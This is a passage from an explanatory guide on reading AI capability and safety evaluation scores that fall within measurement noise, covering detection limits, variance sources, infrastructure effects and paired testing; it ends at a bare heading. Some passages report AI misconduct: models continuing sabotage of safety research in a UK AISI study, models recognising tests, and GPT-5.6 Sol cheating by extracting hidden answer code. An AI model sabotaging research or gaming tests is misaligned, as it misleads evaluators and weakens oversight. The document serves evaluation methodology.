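# How to interpret AI capability and risk estimates that fall within measurement noise

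## What it means for a result to lie within measurement noise

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which evaluators run the system on a fixed set of tasks, grade its output and average the grades into a score. Developers, governments and outside researchers use these scores to compare models and to judge whether a model is able, or inclined, to do something dangerous. Like a kitchen scale, an evaluation has a limited resolution, and many of the results people care about are smaller than that resolution.

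Suppose model A answers 410 of 500 benchmark questions correctly and model B answers 400, so that A leads by 82% to 80%. This lead doesn't establish that A is more capable, because two equally able models would differ by two or more points in either direction in about a quarter of such comparisons. Similarly, if evaluators put harmful requests to a model in 1,000 separate runs and find no harmful answers, the model could still be unsafe. A model that answers harmfully once in every 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of giving no harmful answers in 1,000 runs.

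### Estimates and their errors

The 82% is an estimate, computed from a limited set of observations, of a quantity that nobody observes directly. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes the questions on a benchmark as a draw from a much larger "question universe". On this view, the quantity of interest is the average score over the whole universe, which doesn't depend on which questions happened to be drawn. Chance also affects the answers, because language models usually produce them with some randomness and may solve a problem in one run but fail it in the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for evaluation statistics, notes that the scores from two runs of a single model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models.

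The standard error measures the size of this luck, as the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless repetition of the same procedure would give. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that puts the standard error of the difference between A and B at about 1.8 percentage points, for scores near 80% on 500 questions answered once each (the next section explains where such figures come from). The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, which for A's two-point lead means from −1.5 to +5.5 points. The 95% describes the procedure: if evaluators repeatedly drew fresh questions and built an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval is consistent with B being slightly better, with a tie, and with A leading by five points, which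 would matter to any buyer.

Averaging over repetitions reduces errors that vary from one repetition to the next, but it does not remove a systematic error, which pushes every repetition the same way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If the broken tasks rejected every solution, a five-point lead on the sound tasks would shrink on every run to 3.5 points on the whole set. A narrow confidence interval around 3.5 would then exclude the true lead of five points.

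The noise floor is the size of result that an evaluation produces by chance when there is no real effect. A two-point lead is below this benchmark's noise floor because equally capable models routinely produce leads of that size. The exact floor depends on how often we are willing to mistake a chance result for a real effect, and analytical chemists settled on a way to set that limit in the 1960s.

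### The critical level and the detection limit

Chemists who look for traces of a substance face a simpler version of the evaluator's problem. An instrument's readings vary slightly even on a blank, a sample that contains none of the substance, so a small positive reading may mean a small amount or none. When Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards, studied the question in 1968, his colleagues had no agreed definition of "detection limit". NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account of Currie's paper of the same title by the bureau's successor, describes how he applied eight published methods for calculating the limit to one task, counting a weak radioactive source for ten minutes. The largest resulting limit was nearly 1,000 times the smallest.

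Much of the confusion came from using one name for two quantities, which Currie separated. The critical level is the observed value above which the analyst declares something present, so it is used to interpret an existing result. The detection limit is the smallest true amount that the analyst would declare present with high probability. It describes the method and can be calculated before anyone takes a measurement.

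The critical level and the detection limit both follow from the spread of readings on a blank. Suppose the readings are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the analyst accepts a 5% risk of reporting a substance that is absent. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the critical level is 1.645σ. If the true amount equals the critical level, half of the readings fall below it, and the analyst misses the substance half the time. For the risk of a miss to fall to 5% as well, the true amount must be another 1.645σ higher. The detection limit is therefore 3.29σ, twice the critical level.

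These figures apply when the blank is "well known", meaning the analyst knows its average so well that it adds no uncertainty. If the analyst has only a single blank reading to subtract, the result includes the noise of both readings, and both figures grow by the square root of two, to 2.33σ and 4.65σ. For a difference between two models, the correct multipliers are 1.645 and 3.29, because the 1.8 points already include the noise of both scores and the "blank", the average difference between equally able models, is zero by definition.

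The critical level for A's lead is then 1.645 × 1.8, or about 3 points, and the detection limit is 3.29 × 1.8, or about 5.9 points. An evaluator who uses this benchmark would declare a lead once it exceeds 3 points, but can count on finding one only if A is truly better by 5.9 points or more. If A is truly better by 2 points, the benchmark reveals it about 30% of the time. The Analytical Methods Committee of the Royal Society of Chemistry (2019), in *The edge of reason*, sets out what a reader may infer on either side of the two limits. With the model comparison put into its scheme, the inferences are these:

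| Observed lead | Verdict | True lead, with at least 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.0 points | Not detected | Below 5.9 points |
| 3.0 to 5.9 points | Detected | Above zero |
| Over 5.9 points | Detected | Above 3.0 points |

Readers most often misread the top row. "Not detected" rules out a lead of six points and little else. It also does not make the estimate zero. *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods, including detection and quantification capabilities* (Currie, 1995) advises against reporting such a result as "zero" and asks for the estimate and its uncertainty in every case.

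Currie's test is one-sided, which suits a chemical because its amount cannot be negative. The difference between A and B can go either way, so an evaluator with no reason in advance to ask specifically whether A is better should use 1.96 instead of 1.645 for the critical level. This raises the critical level to about 3.5 points and the detection limit to about 6.5. Evaluators may also need a larger σ. The Analytical Methods Committee warns that analysts often compute σ from readings taken under the same conditions, which can severely underestimate the detection limit if day-to-day variation dominates. Evaluators run the same risk when they take the standard error from a single session on a single set of machines.

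The same scheme applies to the 1,000 runs, but the arithmetic changes because the result is a count. If the grader never raises a false alarm, the background is exactly zero, so the critical level is also zero and one harmful answer is enough to show that the behaviour exists. The detection limit is an expected count of three, which means a model would need a true rate of 3 harmful answers per 1,000 runs before the risk of missing them all fell to the usual 5%.

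### Four states that can lie behind the same result

A result below the noise floor is compatible with four quite different states of the world.

There may be no effect. Wang gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model gets 50 right and another 52. If half the questions that could be drawn are ones the first model can answer, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5, so one should expect a gap of two questions from the draw alone. Currie points out that no measurement can prove an exact zero, and mentions a proposal to test against a small, acceptable amount instead. Similarly, a large enough evaluation could support the claim that model A leads model B by no more than one point.

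There may be a small real effect. A may be two points better, on a benchmark that would miss such a lead 70% of the time. Small effects can also matter, because a deployed model answers a very large number of queries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output would produce about one a day if it received a million queries daily. They also gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An automated judge scored the answers, and even a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag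 at least one answer on 63% of requests if all 10,000 answers to each were harmless. But the same judge found that another model, Olmo-3-7B, gave harmful answers to only 17.9% of requests, so false alarms are unlikely to account for most of the Llama figure unless the judge errs far more often on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

A test may miss a large effect. The tasks may be so hard that strong and weak models both score near zero, or the grader may fail to recognise harmful answers. The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a recent paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested four Anthropic models in 297 scenarios in which they worked as research agents inside an AI company. It found no case in which a model set out to sabotage the research unprompted. The automated judge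 flagged a few cases, but human reviewers attributed these to the judge's errors. All four models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked to, and a model that behaves well because it recognises a test would produce the same zero as one that always behaves well. When the institute instead gave the models a task history in which sabotage was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time. The model may never meet such a history in real work, so this figure measures something different, but the unprompted test alone would not have revealed the behaviour.

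An error in the opposite direction may also mask a real effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) shows how large such an error can be. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out on a computer, under six settings for memory and processing power, with everything else held constant. The model scored 6 points higher with uncapped resources than under strict limits. On SWE-bench, another programming benchmark, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Suppose, then, that model A is truly 6 points better than model B, but its evaluators ran it on tightly limited machines that lowered its score by 4 points. The observed lead would be 2 points, and further runs on the same machines would reduce the standard error without correcting that lead.

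The result is the same number in all four cases, so evaluators need other evidence to tell them apart. More questions and more runs help distinguish a small effect from none, but they don't reveal an effect that the test can't detect or that a systematic error cancels. To find those, evaluators have to plant a known effect and check that the test detects it, or change the grader, the machines or the scenario and see whether the result changes.

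### The two errors to avoid

One error is to treat noise as a finding, as a reader would by declaring model A the better model. Published results long made this error easy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the paper behind Anthropic's statistical recommendations, observed that error bars were noticeably absent from ordinary question-and-answer evaluations, so readers could not tell a lead from a fluctuation. In its work on infrastructure, Anthropic advises scepticism towards leaderboard gaps below 3 points on agentic coding tests until the set-ups are documented and matched. That figure is close to the critical level computed above only by coincidence, since it is based on differences between machines, which add to the sampling error.

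The opposite error is to read a failure to detect an effect as proof that there is none. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of finding the difference that its investigators considered worthwhile. They found no difference and pronounced the treatments equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed for differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also attribute a long delay in recognising the value of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug given after a heart attack, to the many inconclusive results of single trials. Only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, most of them trials of streptokinase, showed a statistically significant benefit, but the pooled results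 showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

With the standard error fixed, reducing the risk of a false finding raises the risk of missing a real difference. An evaluator who wants only a 1% risk of a false finding must raise the critical level for A's lead from 3 points to 4.2, which raises the detection limit from 5.9 points to about 7.1. Currie sets both risks at 5% by default but allows stricter control of whichever error is more serious. In his hypothetical search for chemical precursors of earthquakes, the largest loss that society will accept determines the largest earthquake that may go unannounced, and the instrument's detection limit must be below that earthquake's signal. The corresponding step in a safety evaluation is to state, before running the test, the smallest harmful rate or capability gain that would change a decision. If the detection limit is above that figure, the test could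 well find nothing even when the model's harmful rate or capability gain is large enough to change the decision.

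## Measuring how noisy the evaluation is

The critical level and the detection limit are multiples of the standard error, so an evaluator has to estimate the standard error before interpreting the score. The evaluator can estimate the random part of the error from the number of questions, the rough score and a few repeated runs. The systematic part takes more work to estimate because it comes from the hardware, the software around the model, faults in the tasks and the analysts' choices.

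### Variance from questions and from answers

Wang splits the variance of a score into data variance, which comes from the draw of questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the randomness of the model's answers. If the model solves question i with probability pᵢ, and p is the average of these probabilities, the two parts add up as follows:

total variance = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p(1 − p)

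The first average is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance. Dividing the total variance by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error. For a score of 80% on 500 questions answered once each, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

How the variance divides between the two parts does not affect the total, but it does affect how much repeating the test helps. A model that always solves the same 400 of the 500 questions and a model that solves every question 80% of the time both have a standard error of 1.8 points after one run. Running the first model again adds no information, while repeated runs of the second bring its average score closer to 80%. Real models fall in between. METR, a non-profit evaluation group, reports on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 always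 succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

With K answers to each of N questions, the prediction variance shrinks by a factor of K and the data variance stays as it was:

standard error = √((data variance + prediction variance / K) / N)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* works through a case in which the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and sampling six cuts it by five ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Repetition can help much less than this. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the correlation between repeated results on the same programming question and found values from 0.59 to 0.95. This correlation is the questions' share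 of the total variance, so repetition could remove at most 41% of the variance at the lowest correlation and 5% at the highest.

Evaluators need at least two runs per question to measure the two parts, because a single run mixes the randomness of the answers with real differences between questions (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026). With K runs, the evaluator computes the variance of the results on each question (dividing by K − 1) and averages these variances to get the prediction variance. The evaluator then subtracts the prediction variance divided by K from the variance of the questions' average scores to get the data variance. For example, if five runs give a prediction variance of 0.08 and the question averages have a variance of 0.096, the data variance is 0.096 − 0.08/5 = 0.08. The subtraction matters most when comparing two models. In Wang's test on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics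 problems, with five answers per question, estimates made without it were off by about 70%, and adding more questions did not help.

The standard error of the difference between two models' scores depends on whether they answered the same questions. If they answered different questions, the two variances add, which gives a standard error of 1.8 × √2, or 2.5 points. If they answered the same ones, the standard error is usually smaller, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. Wang compared pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the standard error of the difference is roughly that of a single score, so for two models near 80% it is again about 1.8 points.

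The coincidence has a simple explanation if both models have the same pᵢ on every question and the pᵢ follow a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, in which most questions are either very easy or very hard. Half of each score's variance then comes from the questions and half from the answers. The question halves cancel in the difference, and the two answer halves add up to p(1 − p), the variance of one score. In practice, two models never agree perfectly on which questions are hard, so some variance from the questions remains. On MATH500, Wang found that the answers contributed about twice as much to the standard error as the questions did. For our 500 questions, that ratio gives 1.6 points from the answers and 0.8 from the questions, which combine to √(1.6² + 0.8²) = 1.8. Five answers per question reduce the answers' contribution to 0.7 and the total to 1.1. Repetition therefore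 helps more in a comparison than for a single score.

If new questions are available, running them is better than repeating the same questions. For a fixed number of runs, using more questions reduces the noise from the choice of questions and leaves the noise from randomness in the answers unchanged. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) makes this argument for reworded variants of a programming task and concludes that one run on each of many variants gives the smallest variance. If the data and prediction variances are both 0.08, a single score has a standard error of 1.4 points with five runs on each of 500 questions and 0.8 points with one run on each of 2,500 questions.

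*Adding Error Bars to Evals* also advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In its example with evenly spread pᵢ, now on true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, and asking each question repeatedly can no longer reduce any of it.

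### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far treat each question as an independent draw. But many benchmarks ask several questions about one text, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misreads the text may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one text provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* introduced a correction for this from the social sciences. For each ordered pair of different questions in the same group, the analyst multiplies the two questions' deviations from the average score. The analyst then sums these products, divides by the square of the total number of questions, and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

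The size of the correction varies a great deal. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of three. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Evaluators have to compute the factor from the results because they can't guess it from the test's format. Adding more questions would barely reduce the standard error unless they were about new passages.

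### Agents that take a different path each time

An AI agent works on a task over many steps, running commands and reacting to what they return, so a small early difference can lead it to a different solution. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this changes scores on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They tested three open models in two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and passes its commands to the computer) at two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the combination, the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. One model, Qwen3-32B, averaged 23.9% in one scaffold, but a researcher who ran it once could have reported anything from 21.4% to 26.4%.

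The gap between the best and worst runs overstates the typical error, since it grows with the number of runs. The standard deviation across Qwen's ten runs was 1.4 points, but this understates the standard error because all ten runs used the same 500 tasks and differ only in the model's answers. The formula for the total standard error gives 1.9 points for a score of 23.9% on 500 tasks. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for measuring only the variation in answers.

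Agents' results still varied between runs at temperature zero, because rounding in parallel computations and the way servers batch requests changed some outputs. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations between 1.0 and 1.8 points in the settings for which they give examples. Setting the temperature to zero also changed the quantity they were measuring. The average score of another model, DeepSWE-preview, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold. In the other scaffold, at its normal temperature, this model solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% on all five, so the result of a single attempt depended on chance for more than a third of the tasks.

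When another AI model grades the attempts, the grader adds some variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, reports standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points for two agents over three complete runs. Grading fixed sets of attempts three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79. These figures are rough, since a standard deviation from three runs can easily be wrong by half. They also don't reflect mistakes that the grader makes every time, which need a separate correction.

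### Machines and scaffolds

Anthropic began its infrastructure experiment after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark lists the memory and processing power that each task needs. Anthropic's cluster immediately stopped any task that exceeded those amounts, while the leaderboard's provider let tasks exceed them briefly.

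Anthropic then compared six settings, ranging from this strict limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the listed resources and 0.5% with no limit. Between the strict limit and three times the resources, Anthropic found no significant change in the score (p = 0.40, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 40% of the time). Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the resources, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the agent could now use methods that needed more resources, such as installing large software packages. The total gain of 6 points was significant (p < 0.01).

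The p-value of 0.40 does not show that resources below the threefold level are harmless. If almost 4 points of the 6-point gain came above that level, the score had already risen by about 2 points below it. A 2-point rise with a p-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of around 2.4 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real 2-point gain. Anthropic's 3-point threshold for doubting a lead allows for a spread of just under 2 points across moderate resource settings and 1 to 2 points of sampling error.

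Running both models on identical machines solves only part of the problem, because a memory limit can still favor one of them. In one Terminal-Bench task, some models begin by installing standard data-analysis packages, which exhausts the memory under tight limits, while others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. An evaluator who wants a general comparison therefore has to test more than one limit. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, although it did not measure this. Spreading runs over several days would average out that variation, but not the effect of a fixed memory limit.

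The scaffold can affect scores more than the machines do. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing the scaffold shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also found that some companies that host open models return errors or cut answers short, which a test may count as wrong answers.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how far more tasks can compensate for such effects. They analysed about 31,000 attempts on 22 benchmarks and defined reliability as the share of the variance between models' scores that reflects lasting differences:

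reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/m + R/(nm))

Here M is the variance between models, T the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others, S the variance from models doing better in some scaffolds than others, and R the remaining variance. The evaluation uses n tasks and m scaffolds. As n grows, the terms with T and R approach zero, but S/m stays the same. If S is as large as M and the evaluation uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, however many tasks it has. With four scaffolds, the maximum is 0.8.

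Hardy and colleagues estimate that, on the benchmarks they studied, adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. Reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models and from 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold. A company that will use a model in one particular scaffold can therefore trust the ranking much more than someone who wants to know which model is better in general. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes a minimum test of whether one model is better in general, which is to run both models in each of two scaffolds on the same tasks. If model A leads model B by 4 points in one scaffold and trails by 1 in the other, the gap depends on the scaffold as well as the models.

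Claims about a training method also need repeated measurements across saved versions of the model, because its score moves during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that scores on a set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of small models.

### Broken tasks

More runs and more tasks also don't help if a fixed share of the tasks is faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, using an automated filter that flagged 286 of them. AI agents with access to each task's code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, counting 200 as broken (27.4% of the whole set). Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews put the number at 249 (34.1%). The estimate of about 30% lies between these two figures.

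The faults push scores in both directions. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and some instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour, so correct work fails. Other tests check too little, so incomplete work passes. The engineers named this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The best models now score 80.3%, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks rejected every solution, so many of the broken tasks must accept some solutions. A reader therefore can't correct the score by assuming that every broken task counts against the model. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. New tasks collected by the same method would probably have the same faults at about the same rate.

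### Choices made in the analysis

Analysts can also get very different answers from the same runs. METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

In this formula, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure that had unintentionally biased it toward shallow curves. Extra runs would not have revealed the mistake, and correcting it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

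METR then tried other reasonable choices. Fitting different curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. One reason is that occasional failures on very easy tasks make the standard curve shallower, which moves its halfway point towards longer tasks. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cut the same model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because of a handful of research tasks on which it did very well. Errors in the estimated human working times may inflate the figure by about another 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

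Most of these alternatives stay inside METR's confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Adding tasks reduces that uncertainty. When METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the other errors mostly push the estimate in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. When METR left out the public tasks and adjusted for errors in the working times, the horizon of Opus 4.6 came to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure. The new tasks did little to make the working times more accurate, since METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

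GPT-5.6 Sol is the extreme case. When METR (2026) evaluated it in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), because several of the long tasks then had no data. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. The first interval does not account for the choice of rule, and both of the other estimates fall outside it. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

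### An error budget

An error budget lists every source of error with its size and what would reduce it. The sources in this section respond to extra testing as follows:

| Source of error | More runs on the same questions | More questions of the same kind | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying answers | Shrinks | Shrinks | – |
| Choice of questions | Stays | Shrinks | Give both models the same questions |
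| Questions in groups | Stays | Shrinks only with new groups | – |
| Server traffic, time of day | Shrinks if runs cover several days | Stays if all run at one time | Use dedicated machines |
| Resource limits | Stays | Stays | Match and vary the limits |
| Scaffold | Stays | Stays | Test in more scaffolds |
| Broken tasks | Stays | Stays | Audit and repair |
| Scoring rule or fitted curve | Stays | Stays | Report the result under each choice |

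Suppose that the 500 questions behind model A's lead of 82% to 80% are programming tasks from a limited number of software projects, and that tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together. After one run, variation in the answers contributes 1.6 points to the standard error, as above, but the contribution from the choice of tasks rises from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose also that A ran with three times the listed memory and B ran under the strict limit. If Anthropic's figures carry over, this difference could account for about 2 points of A's lead. In this example, reviewers also caught A exploiting the tests in 2% of its runs and B in 1%, and counted these runs as failures.

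| Error in A's lead, in points | One run per task | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying answers | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Choice of tasks, with grouping | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Combined standard error | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 95% interval for the lead | −1.9 to +5.9 | −0.7 to +4.7 | −0.4 to +4.4 |
| Shift if B had A's memory | about −2 | about −2 | about −2 |
| Shift if exploits count as successes | +1 | +1 | +1 |

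The two random errors are independent, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The two shifts have known directions and belong on separate lines, because including them in the standard error would suggest that repeating the evaluation could reduce them. Broken tasks don't need a line if they give both models the same results. If 30% of the tasks were broken in this way, A's lead on the sound tasks would be 2.9 points instead of 2, but the lead's standard error would grow by the same proportion, so the lead would be no easier to distinguish from noise.

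Even with unlimited runs, the interval would still include zero. Using 1,000 tasks from twice as many projects, with five runs per task, would reduce the standard error to 1.0 points and narrow the interval to between 0.1 and 3.9 points, which just excludes zero. The difference in memory could still explain the whole lead, so the evaluators should rerun both models under the same memory limits before they pay for 500 new tasks.

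## Testing a small difference between two results

Once evaluators know the standard error of a difference, they can test whether chance alone could explain it. They can often shrink that standard error by comparing the two models question by question. If the difference still isn't significant, a separate test can sometimes show that it is too small to matter.

### Comparing models question by question

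When models A and B answer the same questions, subtracting B's result from A's on each question cancels out the difficulty they share. In a paired test, the analyst averages these differences and computes the standard error of that average from their spread.

When each model answers each question once, only the questions on which the models disagree contribute to the lead. Suppose the results behind A's lead of 82% to 80% are these:

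| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 365 | 45 |
| A wrong | 35 | 55 |

The models disagree on 80 of the 500 questions, or 16%, and the standard error of the lead is √((0.16 − 0.02²)/500), or 1.8 points. Suppose instead that they disagree on only 20 questions, of which A gets 15 right and B gets 5. The scores are still 82% and 80%, but the standard error falls to 0.9 points and the 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points. If the models were equally able, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses split 15 to 5 or more unevenly only 4% of the time. A reader who sees only the two scores therefore can't tell whether the two-point lead is noise or fairly good evidence that A is better.

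For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends that developers publish the difference between two models, its standard error, and the correlation r between their scores across questions. The correlation links the paired standard error to the standard errors of the separate scores:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

In the paper's invented example, a model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon by about 3 points on two of three benchmarks. Neither lead is significant in the paired analysis. The only significant difference is Galleon's 2.5-point lead on the third benchmark, which has 5,000 questions.

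Wang shows how much pairing can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

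Pairing and averaging together reduce noise much more than either does alone, because pairing doesn't reduce the noise from the answers and averaging doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions.

Pairing works best on similar models, such as two versions of one model. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same saved model, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Wang found no meaningful difference in an unpaired analysis. In a paired analysis, the difference was 1.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.09). When Wang also averaged each task's results over five consecutive saved versions, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in 2,000 comparisons.

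Error bars on a chart cannot show any of this, because each bar describes one model on its own. They are also easy to misread. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, writes that AI companies usually draw bars of one standard error in each direction, often without a label. If two such bars just touch, the scores are two standard errors apart. The unpaired standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, so the gap is only 1.4 standard errors of the difference (p = 0.16). If two 95% intervals just touch, p is about 0.006. Readers who judge by overlap will therefore find too many differences with one-standard-error bars and too few with 95% intervals. Arawjo also cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test.

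### The smallest difference a comparison can detect

The gaps in the HumanEval table are critical levels, meaning how large an observed difference must be to count as detected. Before running a comparison, an evaluator needs to know the minimum detectable effect, which is the comparison's detection limit at a stated power. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false finding in either direction and ask for 80% power, which is lower than the 95% behind Currie's detection limit.

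The derivation follows Currie's, with different multipliers. An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A normal variable exceeds the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time, so the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above the critical level:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

For models A and B, this is 2.8 × 1.8, or 5 points. On HumanEval, it is about 17 points for the unpaired comparison with one answer per question and 3 to 6 points with pairing and averaging.

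To see what more answers would achieve, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* writes out the standard error:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / N)

N is the number of questions, K is the number of answers per question, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' prediction variances. ω² measures how much the gap between the models' chances of success varies from question to question. In the paper's example, 198 questions, prediction variances of 1/6 and an ω² of 1/9 give a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Even with unlimited answers, it would be 6.6 points. The example contains a small error, because the paper assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which implies an ω² of 1/12. Using that value would lower the 13.2 and 7.5 points to 12.9 and 6.8.

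The same formula gives the number of questions a comparison needs. The paper calculates that 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference and recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. That calculation leaves out randomness in the answers. Including it, with one answer per question and the prediction variances above, raises the number to about 3,900. Models A and B agree more than this calculation assumes, so detecting a 3-point difference between them would take about 1,400 questions, and a 2-point difference about 3,100. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed.

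Developers sometimes save money by testing models on a small selection of a benchmark's questions. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark for the selection to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions, no selection method could do this for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test. Ranking similar models this reliably often took 250 questions, and at that size a random selection did about as well as the specialised methods. When models of similar size were compared on 25 questions, 51% of the pairwise rankings were unlikely to hold on the full benchmark. The 80% standard is also lenient, because it requires a true difference of only 0.84 standard errors, less than a third of what a significance test needs to detect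 a difference 80% of the time.

### Showing that a difference is small

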